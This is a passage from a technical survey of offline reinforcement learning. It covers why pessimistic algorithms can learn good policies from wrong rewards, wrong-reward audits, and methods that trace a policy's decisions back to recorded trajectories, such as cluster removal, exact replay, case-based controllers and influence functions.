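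The length of the runs explains this result. The dataset has no record of what follows a run into the lava, so the algorithm keeps the lowest possible value for the missing steps. Only a policy that reaches the key can stay within the recorded data indefinitely, so its estimated value is higher even if every reward is zero. The researchers call this effect a "survival instinct", but it comes entirely from the low values the algorithm gives missing data. Cloning lacks this effect. The clone takes only actions that are in the dataset, but some of them lead to places where the records stop.

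The two-step example gives a similar result. The table below compares the original dataset with one where R replaces L in one of the ten episodes that begin with A. It uses the penalty of 0.5/√n from the third section.

| Reward used in training | True return with the original data | True return with one record of R |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.5 (B) | 0.5 (B) |
| Zero | 0.5 (B) | 0.5 (B) |
| Random | Usually 0.54 (A, then L) | Usually 0.54, but −0.9 about one time in six |
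| Negated | 0.5 (B) | −0.9 (A, then R) |

With the original data, the policy earns at least 0.5 whatever rewards it is trained on, because the only bad action never appears in the data. Training on random rewards produces the best policy in most cases. These rewards are never negative, so a path with two of them usually has a higher total than a path with one.

A single record of R removes this protection. If the recorded reward is correct, even ordinary Q-learning would learn that R loses 1 and choose A followed by L. If the reward has the wrong sign, R looks like the best action in the dataset.

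### What pessimism does with any reward

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let r̃ be the reward in the training data, whether right or wrong. If an algorithm is pessimistic enough, its policy comes close to solving this problem:

maximise the expected return under r̃, while never leaving the support of the data

The proof covers every reward function that matches r̃ on the recorded state-action pairs but may be very low elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under all of these functions at once. One of them heavily penalizes leaving the support, so a policy that often left it would do badly under that function. The researchers show that this argument applies to several published algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL, when their penalties are large enough.

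The theorem does not show that staying within the data is good, which depends on a property called positive data bias. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible rewards if, for each reward in the set, every policy that solves the constrained problem falls short of the best true return by at most ε. The full definition also allows for policies that solve the problem only approximately.

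In the original two-step dataset, a policy that stays within the data earns between 0.5 and 0.54, so the shortfall ε is at most 0.04 and 1/ε is at least 25. If the dataset also contains one record of R, a policy can stay within the data and earn −0.9. If the set of rewards then includes the negated one, ε rises to 1.44 and 1/ε falls to 0.7.

When the data come from a perfect expert who always makes the same choice in the same state, ε is 0, because a policy can stay within the data only by copying the expert. Poor behaviour can also produce a strong positive bias if the bad runs end early, as in the lava grid. But if an expert occasionally does something terrible, that action is in the dataset, and a wrong reward could lead a policy to choose it every time.

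### Hopper and other robots

The main experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table shows results for ATAC, one of two algorithms in the study that are provably pessimistic. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
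| Hopper, random actions | 1 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Hopper, training history | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, half-trained agent | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert agents | 64 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the half-trained agent's Hopper data, all three wrong rewards gave better policies than the true one. The true reward includes 1 point for every step the robot stays upright, plus its forward speed, so negating it penalises both. Yet the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the recorded data. An episode ends when Hopper falls, so the long runs in this dataset are also the good ones.

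The training history covers more kinds of behaviour, including several ways to stay upright for a long time without hopping well. The true reward made a large difference on this data. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't show how well it runs. HalfCheetah policies trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than a clone, and they did worse on the mixed data in the table.

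The results also varied by algorithm. The Decision Transformer scored between 62 and 64 on the half-trained agent's Hopper data whichever reward was used, probably because it imitates the data and doesn't directly maximise reward. CQL scored 81 on the walker with the true reward but at most 15 with the wrong rewards.

Two choices in the experiments made it easier to succeed with the wrong rewards. The researchers removed the transitions in which Hopper or the walker fell. Had these remained, a policy could have fallen over while staying within the data, and the negated reward would have favoured falling. They also tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each wrong reward using the policy's true score, which someone who had only the wrong reward could not have done. The experiments show that a pessimistic algorithm can succeed with a wrong reward, but not how often it would succeed if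 its settings were chosen in advance.

Li and colleagues note that Shin and co-workers had independently trained good policies on some of the same tasks with zero or random rewards. Shin's team suggested that the algorithms were imitating the behavior in the expert datasets. Imitation can't explain the Hopper results, where the policies did much better than the agents that produced the data.

### Robot arms and safety limits

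The researchers ran a similar test with 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each dataset had ten runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random noise. On a peg-insertion task, a clone succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% with the true reward and 92% with the negated reward.

The negated reward is especially misleading here because it is never below zero and failed runs last longer, so failed runs have higher recorded returns than successful ones. But a failed run stops after 500 steps, while the dataset marks a successful run as complete, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever. The researchers added this marking. In the original tasks, all runs last 500 steps, and the researchers say that the data then generally have no positive bias. Even with the marking, wrong rewards did not always work. On a task that involves inserting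 a hand into a box, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero rewards.

If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays within them, the theorem also implies that a sufficiently pessimistic policy will rarely reach an unsafe state. The researchers tested this on 16 datasets for simulated vehicles by deleting every transition that broke a safety rule and then training as usual. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, counting one where the rounded cost equalled the limit. The best specialised safety algorithm, chosen separately for each dataset, stayed within the limit on seven. However, on the four datasets that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was about 3 to 6 times the limit. Removing unsafe records is therefore a useful precaution, but it does not guarantee a safe policy.

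### When the data work against the reward

According to the theory, an offline policy can succeed either when the reward is correct and the data cover the best policy, or when the data are biased in a helpful direction. Li and colleagues warn that the data can also be biased in a harmful direction, in which case even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

Suppose a hospital gives a reward of 1 for each day a patient is well and 0.5 for each day the patient is stable but ill. Patients who receive drug X recover and go home after three days, and the hospital stops recording them. Patients who receive drug Y stay in bed for the full 30 days of the study. If the algorithm gives no value to the missing days, X is worth 3 and Y is worth 15, before discounting. The policy will prescribe Y, the worse drug, even though the reward is correct. Marking a discharge as a lasting success,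 as in the robot arm data, would correct this.

An auditor therefore needs to know why each trajectory ends. A patient's record may stop because of recovery, death, a transfer or the end of the study, and the algorithm may treat these endings alike unless someone labels them. Doctors may also have chosen a treatment for reasons missing from the records (discussed in a later section).

A similar problem can arise with discrimination. If a lender's records contain almost no loans to some group, a pessimistic policy will tend to avoid lending to them. Changing the rewards on the existing records would do little, because so few of them involve that group. Li and colleagues argue more generally that new reward labels cannot easily remove a social bias from the data.

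Broader data reduce this dependence on recorded behaviour, but they also give the policy more ways to follow a wrong reward. In the Hopper results, ATAC with the true reward scored 102 on the varied training history and 85 on the half-trained agent's data. With the negated reward, it scored 48 and 92 respectively. Designers who are confident in the reward therefore have good reason to collect varied data, but a narrower dataset of acceptable behaviour may be safer when they are not.

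Random data can be the best choice when the reward is reliable. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, studied factory scheduling, where a program assigns the steps of each job to machines to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Their algorithm, which uses CQL's penalty, learned better policies from random schedules than from schedules made by a genetic algorithm, a much stronger scheduling method.

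van Remmerden and colleagues give two reasons. Every run for a given set of jobs has the same number of decisions, so the length of a run can't favour the stronger method. And each reward is exactly the delay that the decision adds, so even bad decisions provide accurate information. But HalfCheetah also has episodes of equal length and a reward at every step, and random data work badly there. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the best score from random HalfCheetah data was 31, compared with 97 from expert data. The difference may be that a random scheduler still completes every schedule and so reaches the late stages of the task, while random leg movements never bring HalfCheetah up to speed.

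### Training on wrong rewards as a test

Li and colleagues suggest training on wrong rewards as a routine check. If a policy trained on zero, random or negated rewards does as well as one trained on the true reward, then good performance does not show that the algorithm learned anything from the reward. They combine the results into an estimate of the positive bias:

estimated bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

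J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and each other term is the true return of a policy trained on one of the wrong rewards. With J* set to 100 and the unrounded ATAC scores, the estimated bias is about 12 for the half-trained agent's Hopper data, 1.9 for the training history and 1.7 for the mixed HalfCheetah data. For the expert Hopper data, the estimate is infinite because all three wrong rewards gave scores above 100.

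Suppose a company finds an error in its reward, corrects it and retrains the policy. If the estimated bias is high, the behaviour may hardly change, and the company would need to change the data to get a different policy.

A low estimate is harder to interpret, because a policy can fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. For example, CQL scored 2 on the walker with zero rewards, but it also scored 2 when the researchers kept the true reward and removed only the records of falls. The missing records were enough to cause the failure, so the score with zero rewards doesn't show that the true reward was essential. The test therefore also needs a control policy trained on the true reward with the same changes to the dataset.

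The test also requires running each policy to measure its true return, which would be unacceptable in a hospital. An auditor could instead compare the actions the policies choose in recorded states. If the actions nearly always match, the reward has little influence on the policy in those states, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether those actions are good.

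## Which recorded trajectories led to a given decision?

An overseer who sees a policy make a bad decision will want to know which trajectories led to it. One way to make this question precise is to ask for the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the dataset would have changed the action. The overseer can check an answer by retraining with the same algorithm without those trajectories.

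Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied the same question for text classifiers in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. They gave two reasons for asking it. A prediction is fragile if removing only a few training points would change it, and a person who can show that those points are mislabelled or irrelevant has grounds to contest the decision.

### Why testing one record at a time fails

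In the two-step example, a learner that considers only the logged actions estimates the value of A at 0.54 and B at 0.5, so it takes A. Any one of the ten episodes with A then L is enough to keep the estimate for A at 0.54, so the policy switches to B only if we delete all ten. If we tested the episodes by removing one at a time, we would therefore conclude that none of the hundred matters.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that when several records carry the same information, removing any one of them has exactly zero effect. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives an example with a small classifier, in which removing a point moves the decision boundary only if the point is alone in its cluster.

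The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, avoids these zeros. It averages the effect of adding a record over every possible order of adding the records to an empty dataset. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the policy takes A and 0 if it doesn't. Only the first A-L episode added changes the outcome, and each of the ten is equally likely to be first, so each gets a credit of 0.1. This division is fair, but it doesn't show that all ten episodes must be removed before the action changes.

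The answer also depends on the algorithm. Suppose the dataset has 106 episodes with A then L and 90 with B, and the learner uses the count penalty of 0.5/√n from the third section. A is then barely ahead of B, and removing any single A-L episode switches the policy to B. Without the penalty, the policy would switch only if all 106 were removed. If removing a small set of episodes changes a decision, this can mean that the decision was nearly a tie, and the episodes in the set may be no different from a hundred others.

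Finding the smallest set by trial and error is impractical even in this tiny problem, because ruling out every set of nine or fewer of the 100 episodes would take about 2.1 trillion training runs.

### Removing whole clusters

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, make the search manageable by removing groups of similar trajectories. Their method has five steps:

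1. Encode the trajectories. A sequence model, such as a Decision Transformer, turns each observation, action and reward into a vector. The average of these vectors is the trajectory's embedding.
2. Cluster the embeddings with X-means, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Embed the dataset. Add up the trajectory embeddings, divide by a constant and apply a softmax, which turns the result into positive numbers that sum to 1. Do the same for the dataset without each cluster.
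4. Retrain. For each cluster j, train a policy πⱼ on everything else, with the same algorithm, settings and initial weights.
5. Attribute the decision. Find the clusters whose removal changed the action most, and among those pick the one whose removal changed the dataset embedding least.

For a state s and the original policy π, the last step is

K = argmaxⱼ dist(π(s), πⱼ(s))

c = argmin W(d, dₖ), over the clusters k in K

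Here d is the embedding of the full dataset and dₖ the embedding without cluster k. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another. Choosing the smallest shift is a substitute for finding the smallest set of trajectories.

The method works on the two-step example if the clustering separates the ten A-L episodes from the 90 with B. The policy retrained without the ten then takes B, and the one retrained without the 90 still takes A, so two extra training runs are enough to identify the ten episodes as the ones that led to the choice of A.

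The main experiments used a grid-world with goals and lava, the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and HalfCheetah.

| Environment | Trajectories | Units clustered | Clusters | Algorithm | Actions changed by removing one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | 60 | Whole trajectories | 10 | Model-based offline learning | 2–14% |
| Seaquest | 717 | 30-step pieces | 8 | Discrete soft actor-critic | 90–94% |
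| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 25-step pieces | 10 | Soft actor-critic | Continuous actions, so no percentage |

Many clusters had recognisable content, such as falling into the lava, refilling the submarine's oxygen or taking long strides. In one grid-world example, the method traced a move to the right to three trajectories, only one of which passed through the cell where the agent made that move. Bootstrapping makes such distant influence likely, just as the records of L affect the choice between A and B.

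Deshmukh and colleagues also compared the policies' own estimates of the value of the initial state. They write that the policy trained on all the data matched or beat the others in all three environments, but the estimates they report support this only in the grid-world. In Seaquest, the full-data policy's estimate was 86.0, while two of the retrained policies had estimates of 87.3 and 89.2. Those two policies were trained without the clusters that the method picked most often, for 31% and 26% of decisions. In HalfCheetah, three of the ten retrained policies had higher estimates than the original. Because these are estimates rather than measured returns, any of them could be an overestimate.

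The grid-world results show how much the choice in the last step matters. Removing the cluster of falls into lava changed the action in 14% of states, at least as many as removing any other cluster did, yet the method never picked it. This is probably because removing it shifted the dataset embedding far more than removing most others did, so the method would usually pick another cluster whenever one also changed the action.

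Ten people who knew the grid-world well took part in a study. In one task, they chose the trajectory that best explained an action from a list containing the method's trajectories, a random trajectory and one from a different cluster. They chose one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time. In another task, they marked every trajectory they considered relevant. Nine of the ten marked one of the method's two trajectories, but the other was marked about as often as a random one.

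Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the remaining 30% in the first task as cases where people failed to identify what had influenced the policy. This assumes the method was right. Agreement would not have proved the method right either, because a trajectory can look like a good explanation without having affected training.

### Two reproductions

Two groups tried to reproduce this work in 2024. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tested four claims:

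- Training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated value of the initial state.
- Trajectories in the same cluster show similar behaviour.
- Distant trajectories influence decisions.
- People correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision.

The original code covered only the grid-world, so the replicators had to write the rest themselves. They found partial support for the first three claims. The evidence from Q\*Bert, an Atari game they added, was weak, and some of the HalfCheetah results did not hold up. Without proper seeding, the clusters changed from run to run. The human study had 20 participants, which they judged too few to support the last claim. Some of the failures may be due to their own agents, which they trained only very briefly.

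In some of their tables, removing the clusters that the method picked most often did not change the action at all. Unless the tables contain an error, the method was attributing decisions to data that had no effect on them. In a grid-world example, removing a cluster left the policy with no information about one cell. All four actions there had equal values, so the new action was arbitrary rather than a move the policy had learned was better.

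In *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) also rewrote the Seaquest and HalfCheetah experiments, tried other ways of clustering and ranked the trajectories within each cluster. They were more positive, concluding that the method is effective, but people in their larger human study found its explanations harder to interpret in the more complex environments.

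### When removal changes nothing, or everything

The method picks a cluster for every decision, even when no cluster made a difference. Suppose the clustering puts five of the A-L episodes in one cluster, the other five in a second, and the B episodes in a third. Removing any one cluster leaves the policy taking A. All three clusters tie for the largest change, which is zero, so the method picks the one whose removal shifts the embedding least. The result looks the same as a real attribution. Such ties could explain the zeros in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tables.

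A more careful version would report that no single cluster changed the action and then test pairs, which would take 45 more training runs for ten clusters. Grouping the data differently may also help. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups trajectories by the policy that produced them. In a hospital, this would mean grouping patients by how their doctors prescribe. That suits an overseer who suspects one doctor, but two doctors with the same habit could still supply redundant evidence from different clusters.

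Seaquest has the opposite problem, because removing any cluster changed at least 90% of the actions. Two policies that picked at random among the game's 18 actions would disagree 94% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues also tested Breakout, which has four actions, and found that removing a cluster changed the policy's choice 67 to 76% of the time, compared with 75% for random choice. The retrained policies agreed with the original hardly more often than unrelated policies would. When every removal changes the action, the change is not evidence about any particular cluster. Many of these changes were probably between actions of nearly equal value, since in Seaquest the original Q-values of the old and new actions differed by less than 2 on average, while the initial state was worth 86.

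Some of the disagreement may come from chance in training. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same data can produce different policies if their random seeds differ. Deshmukh and colleagues kept the initial weights fixed, but removing trajectories also changes which records go into each update together. A fair test needs repeated runs on the full dataset as a control. If the action changes in four of ten of those runs and in five of ten without a certain cluster, the cluster probably has little effect on the action. Removing the same number of trajectories at random would be another useful control.

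Other methods also have this problem. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) found that attributions for a language model trained with reinforcement learning changed from seed to seed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes research on how the data change the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs, which avoids relying on a single run.

The choice of algorithms is another weakness. Soft actor-critic has no penalty or constraint to keep it near the data, and its return collapsed on fixed HalfCheetah datasets, as the second section described. Removing a cluster of trajectories can change its wrong value estimates for unrecorded actions in ways that have little to do with what those trajectories contain.

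Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest analysis with a discrete version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the policy to actions similar to those in the dataset. They report that the same clusters of trajectories were important and take this as a sign of reliability. However, the published shares of changed actions match those for soft actor-critic to four decimal places in all eight clusters, which is almost certainly a copying error. The agreement between the cluster rankings is also weak evidence, because both analyses used the same embedding distances to choose between clusters.

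### Smaller pieces of behaviour

A long trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour, so knowing that it influenced a decision may not help much. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) first divides trajectories into segments. A transformer takes a sequence of states and actions and replaces each step with the closest of a limited set of code vectors, while learning to predict the states that follow. The codes become the nodes of a graph, which a clustering algorithm splits into behaviours. In Seaquest, these include moving down and refilling oxygen.

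The weight of the link between codes cᵢ and cⱼ is meant to group codes that often follow each other and codes that are similar:

wᵢⱼ = Count(cᵢ → cⱼ) + λ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖²

As printed, the formula does the reverse for similarity. With a positive λ, codes that are further apart get a stronger link.

To explain a decision, Rishav and colleagues train a behaviour-cloning model on each group of segments and pick the group whose model predicts the action closest to the policy's. This takes much less computation than retraining the policy, but it measures how closely a group's behaviour resembles the decision, not how much the group influenced it. In the two-step example, ordinary Q-learning takes A because of its false value for R. A model cloned from the A-L episodes also takes A, so the method would attribute the decision to those episodes. In the second state the policy takes R, which no episode contains,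 and the method would still pick some group.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, return to removal and retraining, for policies that balance several objectives. Their version of HalfCheetah has to run fast and save energy, with weights w₁ and w₂ that the user sets. They record 25 runs of the trained policy for each choice of weights, cut the runs into 20-step segments and cluster these. They then train one small Decision Transformer on all the segments and others with one cluster missing. If ΔR₁ and ΔR₂ are the fractions of each objective's return lost when a cluster is missing, its score is

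|w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and removing the long leaps lowers the return for speed by 20% but raises the return for energy by 10%. The score is |0.10 + 0.05| = 0.15. If the removal had lowered both returns by 20%, the score would be zero. The researchers designed the score this way because a loss on every objective may only mean that the remaining data were poor.

The segments come from the finished policy's own runs, not from its training data. *TREX* can therefore show which behaviours a copy of the policy needs, but an overseer cannot use it to trace those behaviours to the original records.

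### Replaying a log exactly

If an agent's learned values are stored in a table, the effect of removing a record can be calculated exactly. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) does this for an agent that drives in the CARLA simulator. The agent sees seven coarse features, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest object, and chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals. It collected its data online, partly with a rule-based teacher, but the analysis treats the finished log as a fixed dataset. A program leaves out the updates under investigation and repeats all the others in their original order, with their original step sizes.

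The experiments concentrate on "bad experiences", such as leaving the road or coming too close to a pedestrian. Each edit either skips the update from such an experience or keeps the update and deletes only the penalty. On the full driving route, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When all the bad experiences from the last 1,200 training episodes were skipped, it reached the goal from none of them, and deleting only the penalties had the same result. Those experiences made up 22% of the updates, and the experiments did not test removing an equal number of ordinary experiences, so some of the effect may come from the size of the edit.

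The researchers examined 47 decisions that altered agents made shortly before failing, all in situations where the original agent would have acted differently. For each decision, they looked for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the difference. They always found a group whose removal changed the original agent's choice, and in 46 cases the agent switched to the exact action that had preceded the failure. For 25 decisions, removing a single experience was enough. Removing a random group of other bad experiences of the same size never changed the choice.

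In one case, the agent steered left and braked at a junction instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, driving straight on from the same state had taken the car off the road. With that record in the log, the value of steering left and braking was 6.14 higher than that of driving straight on. Without the record, it was 1.49 lower, so the agent would have driven straight on. With the record kept but its penalty deleted, the value of steering left and braking was still 0.48 higher, so the decision did not change.

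In 15 of the 46 groups, the decisive experiences were in the state that the rejected action leads to, so they affected the decision through bootstrapping. Removing the ordinary, unpenalised records of the rejected action also changed the choice in six of the 26 decisions where the researchers could test this.

Small groups are partly a sign of near ties, as in the example with 106 episodes. On the full route, the median gap between the two best actions was only 0.009. Starting values can also affect the result, because an action keeps its starting value if the replay skips its only update. Irfan and colleagues trained each stage of the task only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

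The method doesn't work for neural networks, where every update affects many values at once. The alternatives there are full retraining and the gradient-based estimates in the next section.

### Building decisions from recorded cases

Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make recorded cases part of the decision rule, which removes the need to search for the influential ones. Their Accountable Offline Controller estimates the value of each possible action as a weighted average over recorded cases, which an overseer can read.

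The controller first trains a neural network to predict the return v that followed each recorded decision. The inputs are the observation o, the action a and the history h. The network's last layer, l, is linear, and the layers before it compute a vector b(o, a, h), which the researchers call a belief. Training minimises the average of

(v − l(b(o, a, h)))²

Because l is linear, a mixture of beliefs has the same mixture of predicted values. If a new situation's belief is three quarters of one recorded belief plus one quarter of another, the controller can mix the two recorded returns in the same proportions. To choose an action, it goes through four steps:

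1. It samples candidate actions at random, usually 100.
2. For each candidate, it searches the nearest recorded cases for the smallest group whose beliefs enclose the candidate's belief. If beliefs have d dimensions, the group needs at most d + 1 cases.
3. It finds the weights w_c, which are never negative and sum to 1, that bring the mixture closest to the candidate's belief b_t. The remaining distance is the residual, r = min ‖b_t − Σ w_c b_c‖.
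4. It rejects candidates whose residual is above a threshold ε and takes the one with the highest estimated value, v̂ = Σ w_c v_c.

Suppose beliefs have one dimension, and two recorded cases have beliefs of 2 and 6, with returns of 0.2 and 0.6. Candidate X has a belief of 3, which is a mixture of the two cases with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its value is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, and its residual is 0. Candidate Y has a belief of 9. No mixture of the cases equals 9, and the closest puts all the weight on the case at 6, which gives a value of 0.6 and a residual of 3. Without a threshold on the residual, the controller would choose Y because its value is higher. With a threshold of ε = 1, it chooses X, and a doctor could look up the two patients whose cases were used to calculate X's value.

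Sun and colleagues prove that the weighted average differs from the network's own prediction by at most ‖l‖ · r, where ‖l‖ measures how steep the last layer is. In the example, the network predicts 0.1 for each unit of belief, so it predicts 0.9 for Y. The gap of 0.3 equals the bound, 0.1 × 3. The bound does not cover the network's own errors. If the network gives two very different patients nearly the same belief, the residual will be small, but the estimate can still be badly wrong.

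The threshold also works differently in practice, because the researchers keep a fixed share of the candidates, those with the smallest residuals. On a pendulum task where the best possible score is close to zero, the controller scored −1.25 when it kept half of the candidates, −503 when it kept 90%, and −853 when it kept them all, so some limit is essential. But with a fixed share, the controller always keeps some candidates and cites cases for them, even in a state unlike anything in the data. An overseer would also have to check the size of the residual. In a test with a simulated walking robot, the residual rose sharply when the researchers began to disturb the robot's movements.

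On the pendulum task, the controller did not work when it could search only the 10 nearest records. It scored −510, compared with −1.25 when it could search 20.

### Results, including hospital data

Half of the pendulum data came from a system where the motor turned the wrong way, so the controller had to infer from recent history which system it was in. With 100,000 transitions, it scored −1.4, about the same as a planner with a learned model (−1.5). TD3 scored −4.1, and a controller that copied the nearest record scored −557. With 600,000 transitions, the controller improved to −0.6, while TD3 fell to −15.3. On a moon-landing task with a million transitions, the controller and TD3 both scored about 254.

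Sun and colleagues conclude that their method performs as well as the best opaque algorithms. But their comparison is with TD3, which has none of the safeguards from the third section, so it doesn't show how the controller would do against CQL or IQL.

In a maze experiment, four experts each covered part of the route, and none went all the way from the start to the goal. The controller joined their paths, and the researchers could see whose trajectories it was using at each step. They could also steer it by changing the mix of trajectories. With equal numbers from each expert, 42 of 100 runs went through the upper gate and 50 through the lower one. When they kept only a quarter of the trajectories from one expert who used the upper gate, the split was 17 to 75, and the success rate stayed at 92%.

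The medical data came from more than 6,000 patients on a general ward in California, most of them in stable condition. The records contain eight fixed characteristics and 35 changing measurements, such as blood pressure, and the decision was whether to use an oxygen therapy device. Because the data have no rewards, the researchers used an imitation version that averages recorded actions instead of returns. On patients held back for testing, it agreed with the clinicians about as often as a neural network trained by behaviour cloning did. The test did not measure whether patients did better.

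The cited cases may be more useful than the accuracy figure. If some of the cited patients received the device and others did not, the new patient is near the boundary between the two treatments, and a doctor should take a closer look. A nearest-neighbour method can miss this when all the closest patients happened to receive the same treatment. Sun and colleagues also advise caution when the cited cases had very different outcomes.

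The method suits problems with few possible actions. For a walking robot with four joint controls, sampling actions at random gave a score of −90. Sampling them from a cloned policy raised the score to 277, compared with 209 for the cloned policy alone. Each decision could also take up to ten seconds, which is acceptable on a hospital ward but too slow for a robot.

### Cited cases and removed cases

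The controller's list of cases is an exact account of how it calculated a value, whereas removing clusters gives at best an estimate of what influenced a policy. But the list doesn't show which records would have to be missing for the action to change. In the two-step example, all ten records of A have the same belief, so the controller could list any one of them. If an overseer deleted the listed episode, the controller would list another and take A again.

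The network that computes beliefs learned from the whole dataset, so thousands of uncited patients also help determine which patients count as similar. An error in their records can affect a decision without appearing in the list of cited cases.

A doctor who has to justify one treatment would probably find the cited cases more useful, since checking them against the patient's chart takes only minutes. A hospital that discovers a batch of faulty records already knows which records to remove, so it can skip the clustering, retrain the policy several times with and without the batch, and compare the decisions.

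## Can influence be estimated without retraining?

Removing records and retraining takes a full training run for each test. An influence function estimates the result using only the existing policy. The idea comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

### The derivation

Take a model with a single parameter θ and a dataset of n examples. Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on example z, and let L(θ) be the average loss over the dataset. Training finds the value θ̂ that minimises L. The derivation has three steps:

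1. Reweight one example. We give z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ). Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes z.
2. Find how the parameter moves. At the new minimum the slope is zero, so L′(θ) + ε · ℓ′(z, θ) = 0. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ℓ′(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the curvature L″(θ̂). Therefore dθ/dε = −ℓ′(z, θ̂) / H.
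3. Find how the behaviour moves. Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest, such as the probability of some action. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is −f′(θ̂) · ℓ′(z, θ̂) / H.

Multiplying the influence by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z.

We can test the estimate on a clone of the two-step data. Let θ be the probability that the clone takes A in the start state. We code records of A as y = 1 and records of B as y = 0, and use the loss ½(y − θ)². The best fit is θ̂ = 0.1 and the curvature is 1. For a record of A, the slope of the loss is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so its influence on θ is 0.9. Removing that record should lower θ by 0.9/100 = 0.009. Refitting on the other 99 records lowers θ by 0.0091.

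The clone always takes L after A, so its expected return is 0.54θ + 0.5(1 − θ), which rises by 0.04 for each unit of θ. Removing one record of A therefore lowers the expected return by about 0.00036.

The estimate is much worse for large groups. Removing all 90 records of B would leave only records of A, raising θ from 0.1 to 1. The same formula gives an increase of 0.001 per record removed, so it estimates that θ would rise only to 0.19. The formula describes a small change in one weight, and adding up 90 such changes ignores the growing weight of the remaining records.

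With many parameters, the slopes become gradients, which are lists of slopes with one entry per parameter, and H becomes a matrix:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

For a network with 24 million parameters, H is a 24-million-by-24-million matrix, which is too large to invert directly. TRAK, a common shortcut, compresses each gradient with a random projection and builds an approximate H from the compressed gradients. Influence calculations also assume that training has reached a single, well-defined minimum, which is not true of neural networks. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites work by Bae and co-workers showing that practical influence calculations often approximate something other than retraining without the example.

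### From one action to a whole run

If f is the log-probability of one action in one state, the formula shows which records made that action more likely. That may be enough for someone investigating a single decision. But the formula doesn't show whether the action was good, and a policy's success depends on hundreds of actions and how the environment responds to them.

The loss on held-out demonstrations is an easier target, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates influence on a loss of this kind for robot data. But a low loss doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The two clones in the second section both scored 99.9% on expert records but lost very different amounts of reward when they ran.

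Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate each demonstration's influence on the expected return J itself. They study robots trained by behaviour cloning, and score a run as 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The difficulty is that J depends on the physics of the task, for which there is no formula to differentiate. They avoid this with a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

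∇J = E[R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′)]

Here τ is a run of the policy, R(τ) is its return, and the sum covers every state s′ and action a′ in the run. The formula has no term for the physics because changing the policy's parameters changes the probability of each action but not how the world responds. In the two-step clone, the slope of the log-probability is 10 for A and −1.11 for B. The average is 0.1 × 0.54 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.11 = 0.04, which matches the direct calculation.

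Substituting this gradient into the influence formula gives a procedure that people can carry out on a real robot:

1. Run the policy several times and note which runs succeed.
2. For every action in every run, estimate how much each recorded step of a demonstration raised or lowered its log-probability.
3. Add up these effects for each demonstration, counting them as positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones, and average over the runs.

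CUPID gives a demonstration a high score if training on it made the actions in successful runs more likely. This calculation needs trial runs of the policy, so CUPID is not fully offline. To use it on a treatment policy, a hospital would first have to let that policy treat patients.

The scores are also noisy when there are few trial runs. In the two-step clone, each run with A contributes 5.4 to the estimate of ∇J and each run with B contributes −0.56, while the true value is 0.04. With 100 runs, the estimate has the right sign 55% of the time. Subtracting the average return from each run's return, a common remedy, would fix the sign in this example. Agia and colleagues leave such corrections for future work. They point out that choosing which demonstrations to keep requires only a rough ranking, and in their simulated tasks the ranking settled after 25 to 100 runs.

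### Robots, ropes and bookshelves

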